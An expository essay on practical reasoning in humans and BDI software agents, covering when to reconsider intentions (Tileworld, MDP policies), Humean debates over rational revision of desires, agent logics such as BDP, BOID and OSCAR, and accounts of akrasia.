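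$$d_i(\text{rival}) - d_i(\text{current}) > \tau_i$$

Here $d_i$ scores an option on one feature, such as points or closeness, and $\tau_i$ is the threshold for that feature. Pollack and Ringuette's override is the special case in which points are the only feature. To handle the 5-point hole, the designer could add a feature for whether filling a hole would bring the agent's total to 100. The agent compares a new option only with the one it has already chosen in answer to the same question, such as which hole to fill next.

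In Rosie's case, the features might be the price of parts and the time a job takes, and Rosie might reconsider if it can save at least half the price of a tube. It would then reconsider when it could turn up the contrast, which saves the whole price, or repair the old tube, which saves most of it. It would consider the repair even in the two cases where reconsidering wastes time. A spare that costs the same and takes as long to fit would not trigger the override. Rosie would therefore behave just as it did in the original six cases, including the three in which its caution or boldness was not worthwhile. Cariani accepts that an override that takes little computation will make mistakes like these.

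An agent might not store a list of the features that make an option desirable, particularly if a neural network does its deliberating. Cariani suggests that such an agent could keep a rough model of its own preferences for the override to use. The idea comes from explainable AI, where one program gives an approximate account of the factors behind another's output.

One weakness of the proposal is that it checks features separately, so a rival option that is slightly better in ten ways never triggers the override, while a free concert three hours away might trigger it every time. The designer could add features that combine several considerations, but the more they combine, the closer the override comes to full deliberation. The rule is also less general than it looks, because someone still has to choose features and thresholds for each task. Cariani calls for simulations comparing the rule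 with other policies, in Tileworld and elsewhere.

### Whether a complete policy makes intentions unnecessary

An agent would not need to reconsider its plans if it had already worked out what to do in every situation. The solution to a Markov decision process is a policy that specifies the best action in every state. The process lists every state the world could be in and every action the agent could take. For each action in each state, it gives the reward and the probability of each state that might follow, and it gives later rewards less weight. If a hole disappears, the agent looks up the action for the new state.

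The difficulty is the number of states. In *On Approximating the Best Decision for an Autonomous Agent*, Simari and Parsons count the states of a simplified Tileworld without tiles or obstacles, where the agent scores by reaching a hole. On an $n \times n$ grid, the agent can be on any of $n^2$ squares, and each square may or may not contain a hole. This gives $n^2 2^{n^2}$ states, which is 4,608 on a 3 × 3 grid, about a million on a 4 × 4 grid and about 10³² on a 10 × 10 grid. They put the limit for an exact solution at a 4 × 4 or perhaps 5 × 5 grid.

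For larger grids, they used approximations. Some of their agents considered only the nearest one, two or three holes. Another combined the solutions for four overlapping 4 × 4 grids into a 7 × 7 window that moved with the agent. They compared these agents with Schut's adaptive BDI agent, running each 20 times at every rate of change. On a 7 × 7 grid, the agent that considered the three nearest holes beat the BDI agent, even when planning took the BDI agent no time. On a 20 × 20 grid, the BDI agent did much better than the approximate policies in worlds that changed slowly and never did worse, even though each new plan took it two steps.

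On the large grid, the BDI agent could see every hole, while the agent with the moving window could see only three squares in each direction, so the comparison is partly between agents with different information. The policies used less information because nobody could solve the full problem, so the comparison is not simply unfair. But Simari and Parsons call their work preliminary and their approximations crude, and a better approximation might have won.

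A large number of states does not rule out a stored policy either. Go has far more legal positions than the 20 × 20 Tileworld has states, yet programs that learned to generalise from some positions to others play it better than any person. The strongest of them combine a stored policy with a form of deliberation, since they search ahead before choosing a move.

The two approaches are closer than they may seem. Simari and Parsons, in *On the relationship between MDPs and the BDI architecture*, show how to derive a policy from an agent's intentions and intentions from a policy. Their later book, *Markov Decision Processes and the Belief-Desire-Intention Model*, includes both mappings. Van Zee and Icard combine the approaches by building Tileworld as a Markov decision process and testing several strategies for deciding when to reconsider.

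But an intention derived from a policy need not resist reconsideration, as Bratman thinks intentions do. An agent with a complete policy may head steadily for one hole, and an observer could say that it intends to reach that hole. If a better hole appears, however, the agent will turn aside at once. It has no reason to resist reconsideration, because looking up a new action takes negligible computation. Pollack and Ringuette made a similar point about simple tasks, where a separate filter may be redundant because deliberation already takes so little computation.

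If the only purpose of intentions is to save computation, an agent with a complete and correct policy does not need them. Cariani thinks few ordinary plans are like this, and gives as examples deciding when to change the subject of a conversation and how to finish a partly written script. In such cases, it is hard even to list the possible states. A policy also depends on the model that produced it. If someone builds a wall across the grid and the model did not allow for walls, the agent needs a new policy, and its designer has to decide when it should stop and work one out.

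Intentions also help people coordinate. If Anna's sister wants to meet her at four, knowing that Anna will do whatever is best at the time is little help. But a good enough policy could take into account how bad it would be to let her sister down. Anna would then go to the library in nearly every state in which she had agreed to meet there, and her sister could rely on the policy much as she would rely on an intention.

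### When the desire behind an intention has gone

An agent may also have reason to reconsider when its desires change. Cariani gives the example of someone who plans a trip to New York to see a Broadway musical and then stops enjoying musicals. This is a good reason to reconsider the trip, but not necessarily to cancel it, since the traveller may still want to see the city.

Bratman's view of habits explains how an intention can rationally outlast the desire behind it, at least for a while. Suppose Anna's interest in reading a long novel comes and goes. If she reconsidered every time it dipped, she would probably never finish, and she might do better with a habit of reading on without asking whether she still wanted to. One evening, this habit may lead her to read another chapter when, if she had stopped to think, she would have realized she no longer cared how the story ended. Like Rosie's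 choice of the slightly worse tube, Anna's choice is not the best one, but it comes from a habit that serves her well.

However, this justifies only her failure to reconsider. If she does reconsider, and is sure that she has lost interest for good and has no other reason to finish the book, she has already done the thinking. Reading on would save her no further thought and would waste her evening. Bratman's argument therefore supports a tendency not to reconsider settled questions, but it does not show that she should carry out an intention after finding that she has no reason to. Cases where a desire fades only because of a passing temptation are different, and raise the problem of weakness of will.

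A complete loss of interest is often obvious without deliberation, so a sensible habit would be for the agent to reconsider the intention when that happens. Small changes in enthusiasm are harder to interpret and usually matter less, so the agent could ignore them.

The robot that fetches books for Anna needs a similar policy, but the desire that matters is hers. If she loses interest while it is on its way to the bookshop, it will buy the novel anyway unless she can tell it to stop. Reading a cancellation message takes almost no computation, so a cancellation is an ideal condition for the robot's override. If the robot instead stopped at every corner to ask whether she still wanted the book, answering it would soon be more work for her than going to the bookshop herself.

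## How far reasoning can revise an agent's desires

People sometimes lose a desire for no particular reason, as when Anna gets bored with a novel. They can also lose or gain one by thinking, but philosophers disagree about how far thinking can change desires. The disagreement concerns two of Hume's claims: that reasoning from beliefs alone cannot produce a new motive, and that final desires cannot be rational or irrational. A Humean can accept many changes of desire without giving up either claim.

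### Mistaken beliefs

The least disputed changes in desire happen when someone learns that one of their beliefs is false. Anna may long to read the sequel to a novel she is reading until she learns that the author never wrote one. She may want to catch the number 9 bus because she thinks it goes to the library, and stop wanting to when she learns that it goes to the airport. These examples match Hume's two cases of an unreasonable passion.

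Hume was too optimistic in thinking that passions based on false beliefs always yield "without any opposition" when we discover the mistake. A man who learns that the spider in his bath is harmless may still be desperate to get away from it. Hume could reply that the man's fear never depended on a belief about danger, but then correcting beliefs changes fewer desires than Hume suggests.

Bernard Williams describes a similar mistake in *Internal and external reasons*, an essay from around 1980. A man wants a gin and tonic and is about to mix one from a bottle of petrol that he believes is gin. If he drinks it, his desire and his belief will explain why, just as they would if the bottle contained gin. But Williams thinks the man has no reason to drink it and only believes he has one. The mistake fits either of Hume's cases. The man's desire to drink *what is in this bottle* depends on a false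 belief, while his desire to drink *gin* does not, but he is wrong about how to satisfy it.

### Williams's internal reasons

On the simplest Humean theory of reasons, a person has a reason to do whatever would satisfy one of her desires. Williams calls this the "sub-Humean model", because he thinks Hume's own views were more complex, and he develops a broader theory. He calls everything that motivates a person her subjective motivational set, or *S*, which includes loyalties, projects, emotional reactions and habits of evaluation as well as ordinary desires, and need not be selfish. In his later wording, a person has a reason to do something only if there is a "sound deliberative route" to it from her *S*, one that corrects her false beliefs. Williams calls such reasons internal, and contrasts them with external reasons, which a person would have whatever her motives were.

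For Williams, deliberation includes much more than finding means to an end. It can also make a vague end specific. Suppose Anna wants an entertaining evening but has nothing particular in mind, and after some thought she decides on dinner with her sister. The dinner would itself be her entertaining evening, whereas a bus ride to the library causes her to be there. Her desire for dinner is new, but it came from her desire for entertainment, so a Humean has no reason to object.

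Deliberation can also resolve conflicts between desires. If Anna wants to swim and to visit the library, she may realise that she can swim in the morning and go to the library in the afternoon. If she cannot do both, she has to decide which matters more to her. Williams points out that she can do this without assuming that both supply a single commodity, such as pleasure, in different amounts. One desire then overrides the other, which fits Hume's view that only a passion can oppose a passion.

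More controversially, Williams counts imagination as a form of deliberation. Anna may want to live alone in a lighthouse, then lose the desire when she imagines a winter there in detail, without having learned any new fact. Imagination can also create desires. A Humean can say that imagining the winter brought out a liking for company that Anna already had. But Williams admits that there is no fixed boundary between rational thought and inspiration or conversion. The more kinds of thinking count as deliberation, the less it means to say that a person's reasons must start from her existing motives.

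*The Doctrine of Internal Reasons* considers whether the idea of a rationally sound route might undermine Williams's theory from within, even if there are no external reasons. One way to develop this worry is to ask whether the standard of soundness depends on what the agent wants. If Anna is mistaken about whether her bus still runs and has no interest in checking, Williams will still say that sound deliberation would correct her mistake. A standard of good reasoning then seems to apply to her whatever she wants. Williams later answered that anyone who deliberates has a general interest in being right about the facts. This is plausible for the bus, since Anna wants to get somewhere, but it is less plausible that everyone who deliberates has an interest in imagining things vividly.

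### Brandt's full-information test

Richard Brandt proposed a more demanding test. As Adrian Piper explains in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, Brandt calls a desire rational if it survives criticism by logic and the relevant available facts. The person must be vividly aware of all these facts at once, and her desires must have undergone "cognitive psychotherapy", Brandt's term for reflection that appeals to no values. Suppose a man has avoided dogs since one bit him when he was four. He repeatedly and vividly reminds himself that very few dogs bite. If his aversion fades, it was irrational, and if it survives this and every other relevant fact, it is rational.

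Because the reflection is value-free, nobody can use the test to slip in their own view of what the man ought to want. However, vivid awareness can change a desire without showing that anything was wrong with it. If Anna thought vividly enough about digestion, she might stop wanting to eat with her friends, even though that desire was no mistake. Brandt could exclude digestion as irrelevant, but he would need a standard of relevance other than whether a fact would change her desires. A deep compulsion might also survive vivid awareness of every fact and so count as rational.

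In the dog case, a Humean can accept that the facts change the man's aversion but deny that he *reasoned* his way out of it, since he might have known all along that few dogs bite. The repetition may simply have worn the aversion down. Piper suspects that Brandt is "a closet Kantian", for whom beliefs rather than desires set off action.

### Smith's test of coherence

Michael Smith thinks reasoning can go further and correct a person's final desires, which he calls intrinsic, by comparing them with one another. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024), he restates his test from *The Moral Problem* (1994), by which intrinsic desires are open to criticism if they are not suitably general or do not belong to a set that is as coherent and unified as possible.

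Suppose Anna wants her friends, her neighbours and the children in a nearby flooded town to have enough to eat, but has never cared about hungry people abroad. A general desire that nobody should go hungry would unify these desires, much as a scientific law unifies separate observations. If she acquires it for that reason, she will want something new for its own sake, not as a means to feeding her neighbours.

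A Humean can object that scientists look for unity because they think a unified theory is more likely to be true, whereas desires are neither true nor false. Anna can also like jazz and hate brass bands without needing a principle that covers both. Smith accepts that this kind of pressure may not apply to all intrinsic desires, but thinks it applies to some. People revise their moral judgements to make them more general and coherent. Philosophers who think moral judgements express desires, as many Humeans do, should therefore accept that reasoning can put the same pressure on those desires. This is a good reply to them, but a Humean who thinks moral judgements are beliefs can ignore it.

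Smith also finds a kind of coherence within a single desire. Someone who wants something is normally disposed both to enjoy the thought of it and to act to bring it about. If Anna is delighted whenever she imagines playing the piano but isn't at all inclined to learn, her dispositions do not cohere. Smith uses this to explain why vivid imagination can correct a desire, as Williams thought it could.

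In 1994, Smith hoped that everyone who reasoned ideally would end up with the same intrinsic desires. He now thinks his argument failed. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, who consider each other's views carefully and make their own as coherent as they can. Shinger ends up a utilitarian, who wants the greatest total benefit, and Shcanlon adopts a moral theory based on what people could agree to. Smith could say which of them went wrong only by assuming that certain intrinsic desires are correct, but the agreement of ideal reasoners was supposed to show which ones are. He had tried to blame such disagreements on group-think or intellectual arrogance, but could not define either without making the same assumption.

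Without that argument, coherence can change what Anna wants, but the result may depend on what she wanted at first. This conclusion is much closer to Hume's view than Smith intended. Smith now starts from the idea that some kinds of thing have a built-in standard. A good parasite, for example, is one that lives successfully off its host. Smith thinks there is also a standard for being a good agent, and that moral requirements for every agent capable of reflection follow from it. David Enoch has objected to arguments of this type on the grounds that a person can ask why she should care about being a good agent.

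### A final desire with no earlier basis

A person can acquire a new final desire for the sake of an old one. Reitsma, in *How a Modern-Day Hume Can Reject a Desire Categorically*, describes David Schmidtz's example of someone who wants her life to have meaning and realises that caring about some new goal for its own sake will give it more. Anna might take up birdwatching for this reason and come to love it. Her earlier desire gave her a reason to look for a new end, so a Humean can accept the change. But she could not have come to love birdwatching just by concluding that loving it would be good for her.

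Philosophers disagree much more about whether reasoning could give someone a final desire with no basis in any earlier desire. Williams discusses Owen Wingrave, a character in a story by Henry James, whose family insists that he join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life. If his family thinks he has a reason to join despite this, they must mean an external reason. Williams argues against such reasons in four steps.

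1. If something is a reason for Owen to join, it must be possible for him to join *for* that reason, so that it helps explain his action.
2. An external reason cannot explain his action by itself, because he would have it even if he were not motivated. He has to come to believe that it is a reason.
3. This belief must bring a new motive, and he must reach it by deliberating correctly. It is not enough for a moving speech to win him over.
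4. Correct deliberation has to start from a motive. If it starts from one Owen already has, the reason was internal. If he has no such motive, there is nothing for it to start from.

The last step assumes much of what Hume's opponents deny. Nagel thought a person could acquire a desire just by recognising a reason, as someone may come to want to prevent tomorrow's toothache. John McDowell rejects the third step. He suggests that a person might come to see a reason correctly through something like a conversion, even if he could not have got there by deliberating from his old motives. This view allows for external reasons, but on it reasoning does not produce the new motive.

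An opponent could also say that rational people have a standing desire to do whatever they have reason to do, and that Owen's new belief would activate this desire. Williams answers that this does not explain what Owen would believe. On the account he criticises, "there is a reason to join" means roughly that Owen would want to join if he deliberated rationally, which is the claim in dispute.

Williams accepts the awkward consequence that a man can have no internal reason to take medicine he needs. This is so if he has no interest in the medicine, his indifference does not depend on a false belief, and no deliberation from his other motives would change it. Williams adds that we can seldom know all this about anyone. When people insist that such a man has a reason, they may be assuming that deep down he wants to be well. They can still call him imprudent, or call a different man cruel or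 selfish, without claiming that either is irrational.

### Indifference to future Tuesdays

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) gives a harder case. A man cares about his future pains in the usual way, except for those that will come on a Tuesday. On Monday, he would choose agony on Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. He knows the agony will be his and will hurt as much as on any other day. When Tuesday comes, he hates the agony as anyone would.

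The man who is indifferent to agony on Tuesday has no false belief for Hume to correct. He could also pass Brandt's test, since we can suppose that his indifference survives even the most vivid awareness of what Tuesday will be like. Williams might find another motive for him to avoid the agony, such as a wish not to spend Wednesday recovering, but that wish is about Wednesday and leaves his indifference to Tuesday's agony unchanged.

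Smith's test comes closest to identifying a fault, because an aversion to pain with an exception for Tuesdays is less general than an aversion to pain. But Anna may love her own town more than an identical one nearby, and most people would not call this irrational. The Tuesday exception seems worse because the day of the week does not make pain any less bad. That is a judgement about what is worth caring about, not just about whether the man's desires fit together.

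A man who doesn't care what happens to him on future Tuesdays, but does care once Tuesday comes, has desires that conflict over time. To save a few pounds, he might book a tooth extraction without anaesthetic for Tuesday, knowing that once it starts he would give all his savings to stop it. A Humean who wants to criticise him for this needs a principle that he should now give weight to desires he will have later. That principle is hard to derive from his present desires, because all the suffering will come on Tuesday and he doesn't yet care what happens to him then.

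Parfit concludes that some final desires are irrational in themselves. In *Parfit's Mistaken Metaethics*, Smith rejects Parfit's wider case against all subjectivist theories, which base reasons on desires. Sharon Street thinks a subjectivist should say that a man who knowingly chooses agony over a mild ache makes no mistake. She argues that once we imagine in detail a creature who was consistently like this, he seems alien rather than irrational. Her answer is consistent, and our sense that he is irrational may partly reflect a suspicion that no real person could be like this without being confused. But it is hard to believe that nothing has gone wrong when he makes this choice.

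The case of the man who does not care about Tuesdays counts against the claim that final desires are beyond rational criticism. But even if he is irrational, it does not follow that he could reason from his beliefs alone to caring about Tuesdays.

### Desires about desires

Harry Frankfurt thinks a person can criticise her own desires by having desires about them, which he calls second-order desires. An unwilling addict wants heroin, but she wants this craving not to control what she does. According to Frankfurt, what she cares about, such as her family or her health, gives her weightier reasons than the craving does, even if the craving is more intense.

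Critics have objected that a second-order desire is just one more desire. If the addict's craving needs the approval of a second-order desire before it counts as her own, the second-order desire may need the approval of a third-order one, and so on. If the second-order desire needs no approval, it is unclear why the craving does. Frankfurt later answered that the series can stop when a person is satisfied with a desire, meaning roughly that she has no wish to change it. This stops the regress without adding another desire, but someone brought up to be servile may also have no wish to change her servile desires.

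Frankfurt also discusses a loving mother who, while bathing her baby, has a sudden impulse to drown him. He thinks it is preposterous to say that the impulse gives her even a weak reason to do it. A simple Humean theory seems to imply that she does have a reason, though one vastly outweighed by her other desires. Reitsma suggests that a Humean can avoid this implication by appealing to a personal ideal. The mother cares about being a certain kind of parent, and her ideal includes a rule that such impulses do not count as reasons at all. The rule has authority only because she cares about the ideal, so the explanation remains Humean.

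This works for a mother who holds the ideal, but it implies that a mother who didn't care about any such ideal would have a slight reason to drown her baby. Holding the ideal may also leave a mother's impulse just as strong, even though she gives it no weight in deliberation.

It is not always clear whether a second-order desire or a requirement of rationality explains an agent's motivation. James Dreier used a second-order desire to explain why moral judgements tend to motivate people. Zhang (2021), in *Motivational Internalism and the Second-Order Desire Explanation*, argues that having this desire is part of being rational, because it makes a person's other desires more unified and coherent. If so, a Humean who relies on it has accepted something like Smith's coherence requirement, but describes it as a desire.

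### Desires as defaults

Rao and Georgeff applied commitment only to intentions because an agent "has no direct control over its beliefs and desires". The agent still has indirect control, since their interpreter follows a rule, supplied by the designers, that drops desires the agent believes are fulfilled or impossible. A Humean has no reason to object to this kind of revision. The design has no step in which the agent considers whether a desire is worth pursuing.

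Richmond Thomason's logic BDP includes a step in which reasoning can remove some of an agent's desires. In the working paper *Desires and Defaults* (2010), Thomason observes that AI planning programs usually receive their goals in advance, whereas people often give up goals while planning. Someone may list places to visit on holiday, find that the travel would cost too much, and remove some of them. Thomason calls the initial desires wishes and the ones that survive wants. These wants are close to what BDI designers call goals.

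He represents wishes as defaults, which are rules that hold unless something defeats them. A desire default, $A \hookrightarrow_D C$, means roughly "if $A$, I would like $C$", and a belief default, $A \hookrightarrow_B C$, means "if $A$, then presumably $C$". The agent's conclusions, including its wants, form a consistent set called an extension. If the agent has already concluded $A$, it may add $C$ from a desire default only if

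- $C$ is consistent with the whole extension, and
- no belief defaults that apply at that stage imply that $C$ is false.

Thomason's example is a hiker who thinks it will rain, expects to get wet if it does, and would like to stay dry. The expectation defeats the wish, so the hiker concludes that she will get wet. Without the second condition, she could conclude that she would stay dry because she wanted to, which would be wishful thinking.

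Suppose the hiker would also like to change into dry clothes if she gets wet. To do this she would have to go home, which means two extra hours of walking that she would rather avoid. There are now two reasonable extensions. In one she gets dry and walks further, and in the other she stays wet and avoids the walk. The logic gives no way to choose between them. Thomason thinks it should only make the options clear, and that numerical utilities should be used to compare how much the hiker wants each outcome.

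The rule that beliefs take priority does not prevent every kind of wishful thinking. Suppose an agent would like decaf coffee and believes that it can have decaf only if the café has some. Starting from the wish, the logic adds "I have decaf" and then "the café has decaf", without any evidence. Thomason identifies this problem in the basic version of the logic, before he adds planning. Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts (2022), in *BOID*, suggest solving it with some rules that run backwards from a purpose to what it requires. The wish for decaf then leads the agent to check whether the café has any, rather than to believe that it does.

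In BDP, either a belief or a competing desire can defeat a wish, and the designer's rule gives beliefs priority. A defeated wish remains among the defaults, so the hiker's wish to stay dry can become a want again if the forecast improves. BDP therefore revises which desires an agent pursues but leaves its basic wishes alone, and a Humean can accept this. A Humean can also accept BDP's conditional wishes, though they may look like desires that come from beliefs. Believing that she is wet gives the hiker a new want, but a Humean can say that she already had a general desire to change out of wet clothes.

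### Fixed priorities in BOID

BOID, which Jan Broersen and others introduced in the early 2000s, adds obligations to beliefs, intentions and desires. It represents all four as default rules, and a function gives each rule a priority. Pandžić and colleagues explain that a "social" agent applies its obligation rules before its desire rules, and a "selfish" agent does the reverse.

Suppose Anna has promised to meet her sister at four and would also like to go to a concert then, but can't do both. The program has one rule that gives her an obligation to meet her sister if she has promised to, and another that gives her a desire to attend the concert if there is one. It applies the rule with the highest priority first, then skips any rule whose conclusion would conflict with the result.

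| Order of priority | What the program does | Resulting goal |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs, obligations, desires | Adds the meeting, then skips the concert | Meet her sister |
| Beliefs, desires, obligations | Adds the concert, then skips the meeting | Attend the concert |
| Beliefs, desires, obligations, but Anna believes that she cannot get a ticket | Skips the concert, then adds the meeting | Meet her sister |

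Intentions fit into the same scheme. If Anna already intended to attend the concert, she would still go under an order that placed intentions above obligations, but she would go to her sister under the opposite order.

The designer can also rank individual rules. In one of Pandžić and colleagues' examples, an agent on its way to meet a friend for lunch sees a drowning child. Keeping the promise to the friend and helping the child are both obligations, so the designer gives the rule about helping the child a higher priority. Pandžić and colleagues object that this produces the right action without representing why it is right. Their revised system, BOID*, adds rules that state a purpose, such as helping the child in order to save a life. The agent can then compare saving a life with keeping a promise, which makes its choice easier to understand, but something still has to rank those two purposes.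 This resembles the problem Frankfurt faced, because each explanation of a priority can rest on a further priority.

In the concert example, the designer's ordering settles the conflict and leaves Anna's desire in place. A Humean can accept this but might object to an obligation rule that leads to action without any desire. Smith could count the rule as a desire in his broad sense. Sinhababu would look for an aversion to breaking promises, which BOID does not require the agent to have.

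### Pollock's likings

John Pollock's OSCAR lets an agent evaluate its desires. Hitchcock, in *Pollock on Practical Reasoning*, calls it a belief-desire-intention-liking model. Its basic evaluations are situation-likings, feelings about how much the agent likes its whole situation as it believes it to be. Pollock thought people could tell whether they prefer one situation to another by *more* than they prefer a third to a fourth, and he used such comparisons to put likings on a numerical scale. Because an agent cannot assess every situation in full, it also has feature-likings, quicker reactions to particular features.

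In Pollock's OSCAR, desires encode goals and start planning. Some come from built-in dispositions, such as the disposition to relieve hunger, and others come from reasoning about what the agent would like. Suppose Anna wants to go to the pool. She thinks there is a 30% chance that it will be quiet, which she would like to degree 8, and a 70% chance that it will be crowded, which she would like to degree −2. The expected liking is 0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × (−2) = 1. If the expected liking for an afternoon at the library is 4, her desire for the pool is open to criticism. In a fully rational agent of Pollock's kind, concluding that a goal is unsuitable would remove the desire for it, and concluding that a goal is suitable would create a desire for it.

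Hitchcock thinks OSCAR improves on the BDI model because it does not treat desires as final. An addict can judge that she would be better off without her craving, and in OSCAR this judgment can be explained by how much she would like the life the craving leads to. He also prefers likings to pleasure as the basic measure, since a person might like being a dissatisfied Socrates more than being a contented pig.

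Likings can be mistaken too, but only if they depend on false beliefs. If Anna is enjoying a concert because she thinks the orchestra is playing live, but it is miming to a recording, the model evaluates the concert by how much she would like it if she knew. If all her relevant beliefs are correct, OSCAR provides no way to criticise what she likes.

Hitchcock presents the rational criticism of desires as a point against Hume, but a Humean could accept most of it. Hume traced desires to the prospect of pleasure or pain, and likings have a similar role in Pollock's OSCAR. OSCAR uses its beliefs and likings together to revise its desires, following a procedure its designer supplied, but its most basic likings can be criticized only through beliefs. The man who is indifferent to future Tuesdays could not be criticized if, on every other day, he really did like situations that led to agony on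 a Tuesday as much as those that did not. A Humean should object only if Pollock uses "desire" to cover everything that motivates an agent at the most basic level, and OSCAR's likings suggest that he does not.

The contrast with BDI is also smaller than Hitchcock suggests. Pollock says in *Planning Agents* that OSCAR has the same general structure as BDI systems. Wooldridge's loop already has a function that generates desires, so a BDI designer could use likings to calculate an agent's desires in each cycle. OSCAR adds an explicit account of what such a function should measure.

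Hitchcock sees a problem with OSCAR acting on its strongest present desire. Someone stranded with very little water may have worked out that she must ration it but be fiercely thirsty now. Hitchcock thinks a rational agent needs some way to override the thirst and keep to the plan. Pollock seems to assume that a fully rational agent's reasoning would make the thirst give way, but he admits that human desires do not reliably follow such reasoning.

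## How an agent can reason correctly and still not act

Anna's doctor tells her that swimming would help her bad back. She correctly concludes that it would be best to swim before work tomorrow. At eight the next morning she is still in bed. Her reasoning may have been faultless. After reaching her conclusion, she still had to want to swim, form an intention to swim, and get up and do it, and she could have failed at any of these points.

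### From judgement to desire, intention and action

Perhaps Anna is listless after weeks of poor sleep. She accepts everything the doctor said but feels no inclination to go. The equivalent in a BDI program is a belief that generates no goal. Her book-fetching robot might store the belief that it would be best to fetch the neighbour's medicine, but if that belief matches no recipe's trigger, the interpreter has no option to select.

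Or perhaps Anna does want to swim but also wants to sleep late. She keeps putting off the decision and falls asleep without setting an alarm, so she has a desire but no intention. A program fails this way if it generates options and then selects none of them, for instance because its designer required the best option to beat the others by some margin. Jason avoids this by taking the first applicable recipe, though that recipe may be a bad choice.

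Finally, Anna may have decided to swim and set an alarm for six. When it rings, she still thinks she ought to get up, but she turns it off and stays in bed. This is akrasia at the moment of action. In a program, it corresponds to an intention whose next step never runs. Rao and Georgeff let an intention wait for a condition or for its turn behind other intentions, so it could wait forever if the condition never came true or an earlier task never finished. Waiting is sometimes correct, since Anna's intention should not run until six.

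Sinhababu holds that an intention is a desire that a person would act on, without further reasoning, once she believed the time had come. The alarm case is awkward for this view because Anna believes the time has come but does not get up, which on this view suggests that she never intended to. Sinhababu could answer that she had the tendency to get up but something blocked it.

Akrasia can also begin before the moment of action. Wallace (2001) argues that people can commit themselves to ends they do not endorse. For example, Anna might decide to stay up watching films even though she thinks this is a bad decision, and then carry it out efficiently. In a program with the same fault, every stage would run, but the stage that selects options would not follow the agent's own ranking of them.

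Someone who saw only that Anna was in bed at eight could not tell which of these had happened. With a BDI program, the programmer can check whether the agent had a goal and whether it had an intention. Rao and Georgeff expected separate data structures for beliefs, desires and intentions to make systems easier to maintain and verify, and being able to trace a failure in this way is an example.

### Irrationality and malfunction

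If Anna had stayed in bed because her legs were numb, nobody would call her irrational. One way to distinguish this inability from akrasia is to ask whether a stronger reason would have made her get up. With numb legs, she could not have left her bed even if the house had been on fire. If she was akratic, she would have left, because she was able to respond to reasons and had failed to respond to her reason for getting up.

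Listlessness is harder to classify. Someone with severe depression may not respond even to very strong reasons, and that failure seems more like an illness than a mistake. Anna's tiredness is probably milder, and she might have gone to the pool if a friend had been waiting there. Indecision is irrational when deciding would be easy and delay is harmful, but not when more information is coming.

A program can fail by departing from its specification, as when a motor breaks, or by doing exactly what the programmer wrote when the programmer wrote the wrong thing. A robot with no recipe for fetching medicine fails in the second way. Calling it irrational would add nothing, because it treats the belief that fetching the medicine is best like any other stored fact, such as the library's opening hours. The word would better fit an agent that normally acts on its own ranking of options but sometimes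 ranks one option first and carries out another.

### Korsgaard's two kinds of doubt

In *Skepticism about practical reason* (1996, first published in 1986), Korsgaard distinguishes two doubts about whether reason can direct action. Content scepticism is doubt about whether rational principles give any guidance on what to choose. Motivational scepticism is doubt about how far reason can serve as a motive. For example, a content sceptic may doubt that reason forbids breaking promises, while a motivational sceptic may doubt that recognising such a prohibition could move someone with no desire to keep her word.

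Korsgaard argues that motivational scepticism has no force of its own. Russell sets out her reasoning in *Practical Reason and Motivational Scepticism*.

1. A reason for action must be capable of motivating people *in so far as they are rational*.
2. People are not always rational. Rage, grief or illness, for instance, can stop a reason from having its effect.
3. So if a consideration fails to move someone, it may still be a reason for her.
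4. To show that reason alone cannot motivate, a sceptic therefore has to show that there are no principles of pure practical reason, which is content scepticism.

Korsgaard calls it "true irrationality" when someone recognises a reason but fails to respond to it. This can happen even in means-end reasoning. She imagines a being that can work out the means to its ends but is not motivated by its conclusions. On her reading, Hume would have to say that a person who ignores an obvious means does not really want the end, or wants something else more.

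It is less clear that a being could be like this all the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* mentions the view that part of having a desire or an intention is having some tendency to take suitable means to it. If Anna had never done anything to help her back, under any circumstances, it would be hard to say in what sense she wanted to help it. On this view, only someone who usually takes the means to her ends could be truly irrational.

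Russell objects that Korsgaard tells us what a rational person must be like without explaining how reason could move anyone. He compares her to someone who claims that there are cold flames that still set things alight. Asked how, the person replies that anything the flames fail to light must not be flammable. Korsgaard likewise says that anyone whom reason fails to move is not being rational. The Humean at least identifies a source of motivation in the desires people already have.

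Korsgaard answers that nobody demands a special mechanism to explain why rational people believe the conclusions of sound arguments. Russell thinks action needs more explanation than belief because action changes the world. This reply is not very strong, because forming a belief is also an event with causes, and Humeans do not have a full account of how desires move people either. But Russell is right that Korsgaard's argument leaves open whether people have the capacity she describes. Her first premise guarantees that any reason can move a rational person, but not that principles of pure reason can.

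### Whether Humeans can allow irrational action

Hubin (1999), in *What's Special About Humeanism*, who defends the Humean theory of reasons, agrees that people sometimes have no motivation to do what they judge they have most reason to do. In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* (1997), Korsgaard argues that Humeans cannot allow for this. Sinhababu (2011), in *The Humean Theory of Practical Irrationality*, reconstructs her target as two claims that many Humeans accept together:

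- People do whatever they expect to satisfy their desires best.
- It is rational for people to do whatever they expect to satisfy their desires best.

If both are true, everyone always acts rationally. Even Williams's man who mistakes petrol for gin acts rationally, given what he believes. Korsgaard's example of real irrationality is Howard, a man in his thirties who will die by fifty unless he has a course of injections now. He knows this, and he admits that many more happy years would be a greater good than being spared the needle. He still refuses, because injections horrify him.

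Sinhababu replies that we should measure desire differently in the two claims. What a person does depends on the force of her desires at the moment of action, which vivid sights and images can increase, but what it is rational for her to do depends on the lasting strength of those desires. A sleeping smoker can want to quit more than he wants to smoke, even though he would light a cigarette if he woke up in a smoky bar. He may stay away from such bars because he knows this.

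In an invented numerical example, Howard's desire to live past fifty has a lasting strength of 10, and the injections would raise his chance of doing so from 10% to 90%. His aversion to the injections has a lasting strength of 3, but the sight of the needle quadruples its force.

| | For the injections | Against the injections | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting strength | 10 × 0.8 = 8 | 3 | Having them is rational |
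| Force at the clinic | 10 × 0.8 = 8 | 3 × 4 = 12 | He refuses |

Howard therefore acts irrationally without any false belief. If the needle only doubled the force of his aversion, the aversion would count for 6, and he would be frightened but go ahead.

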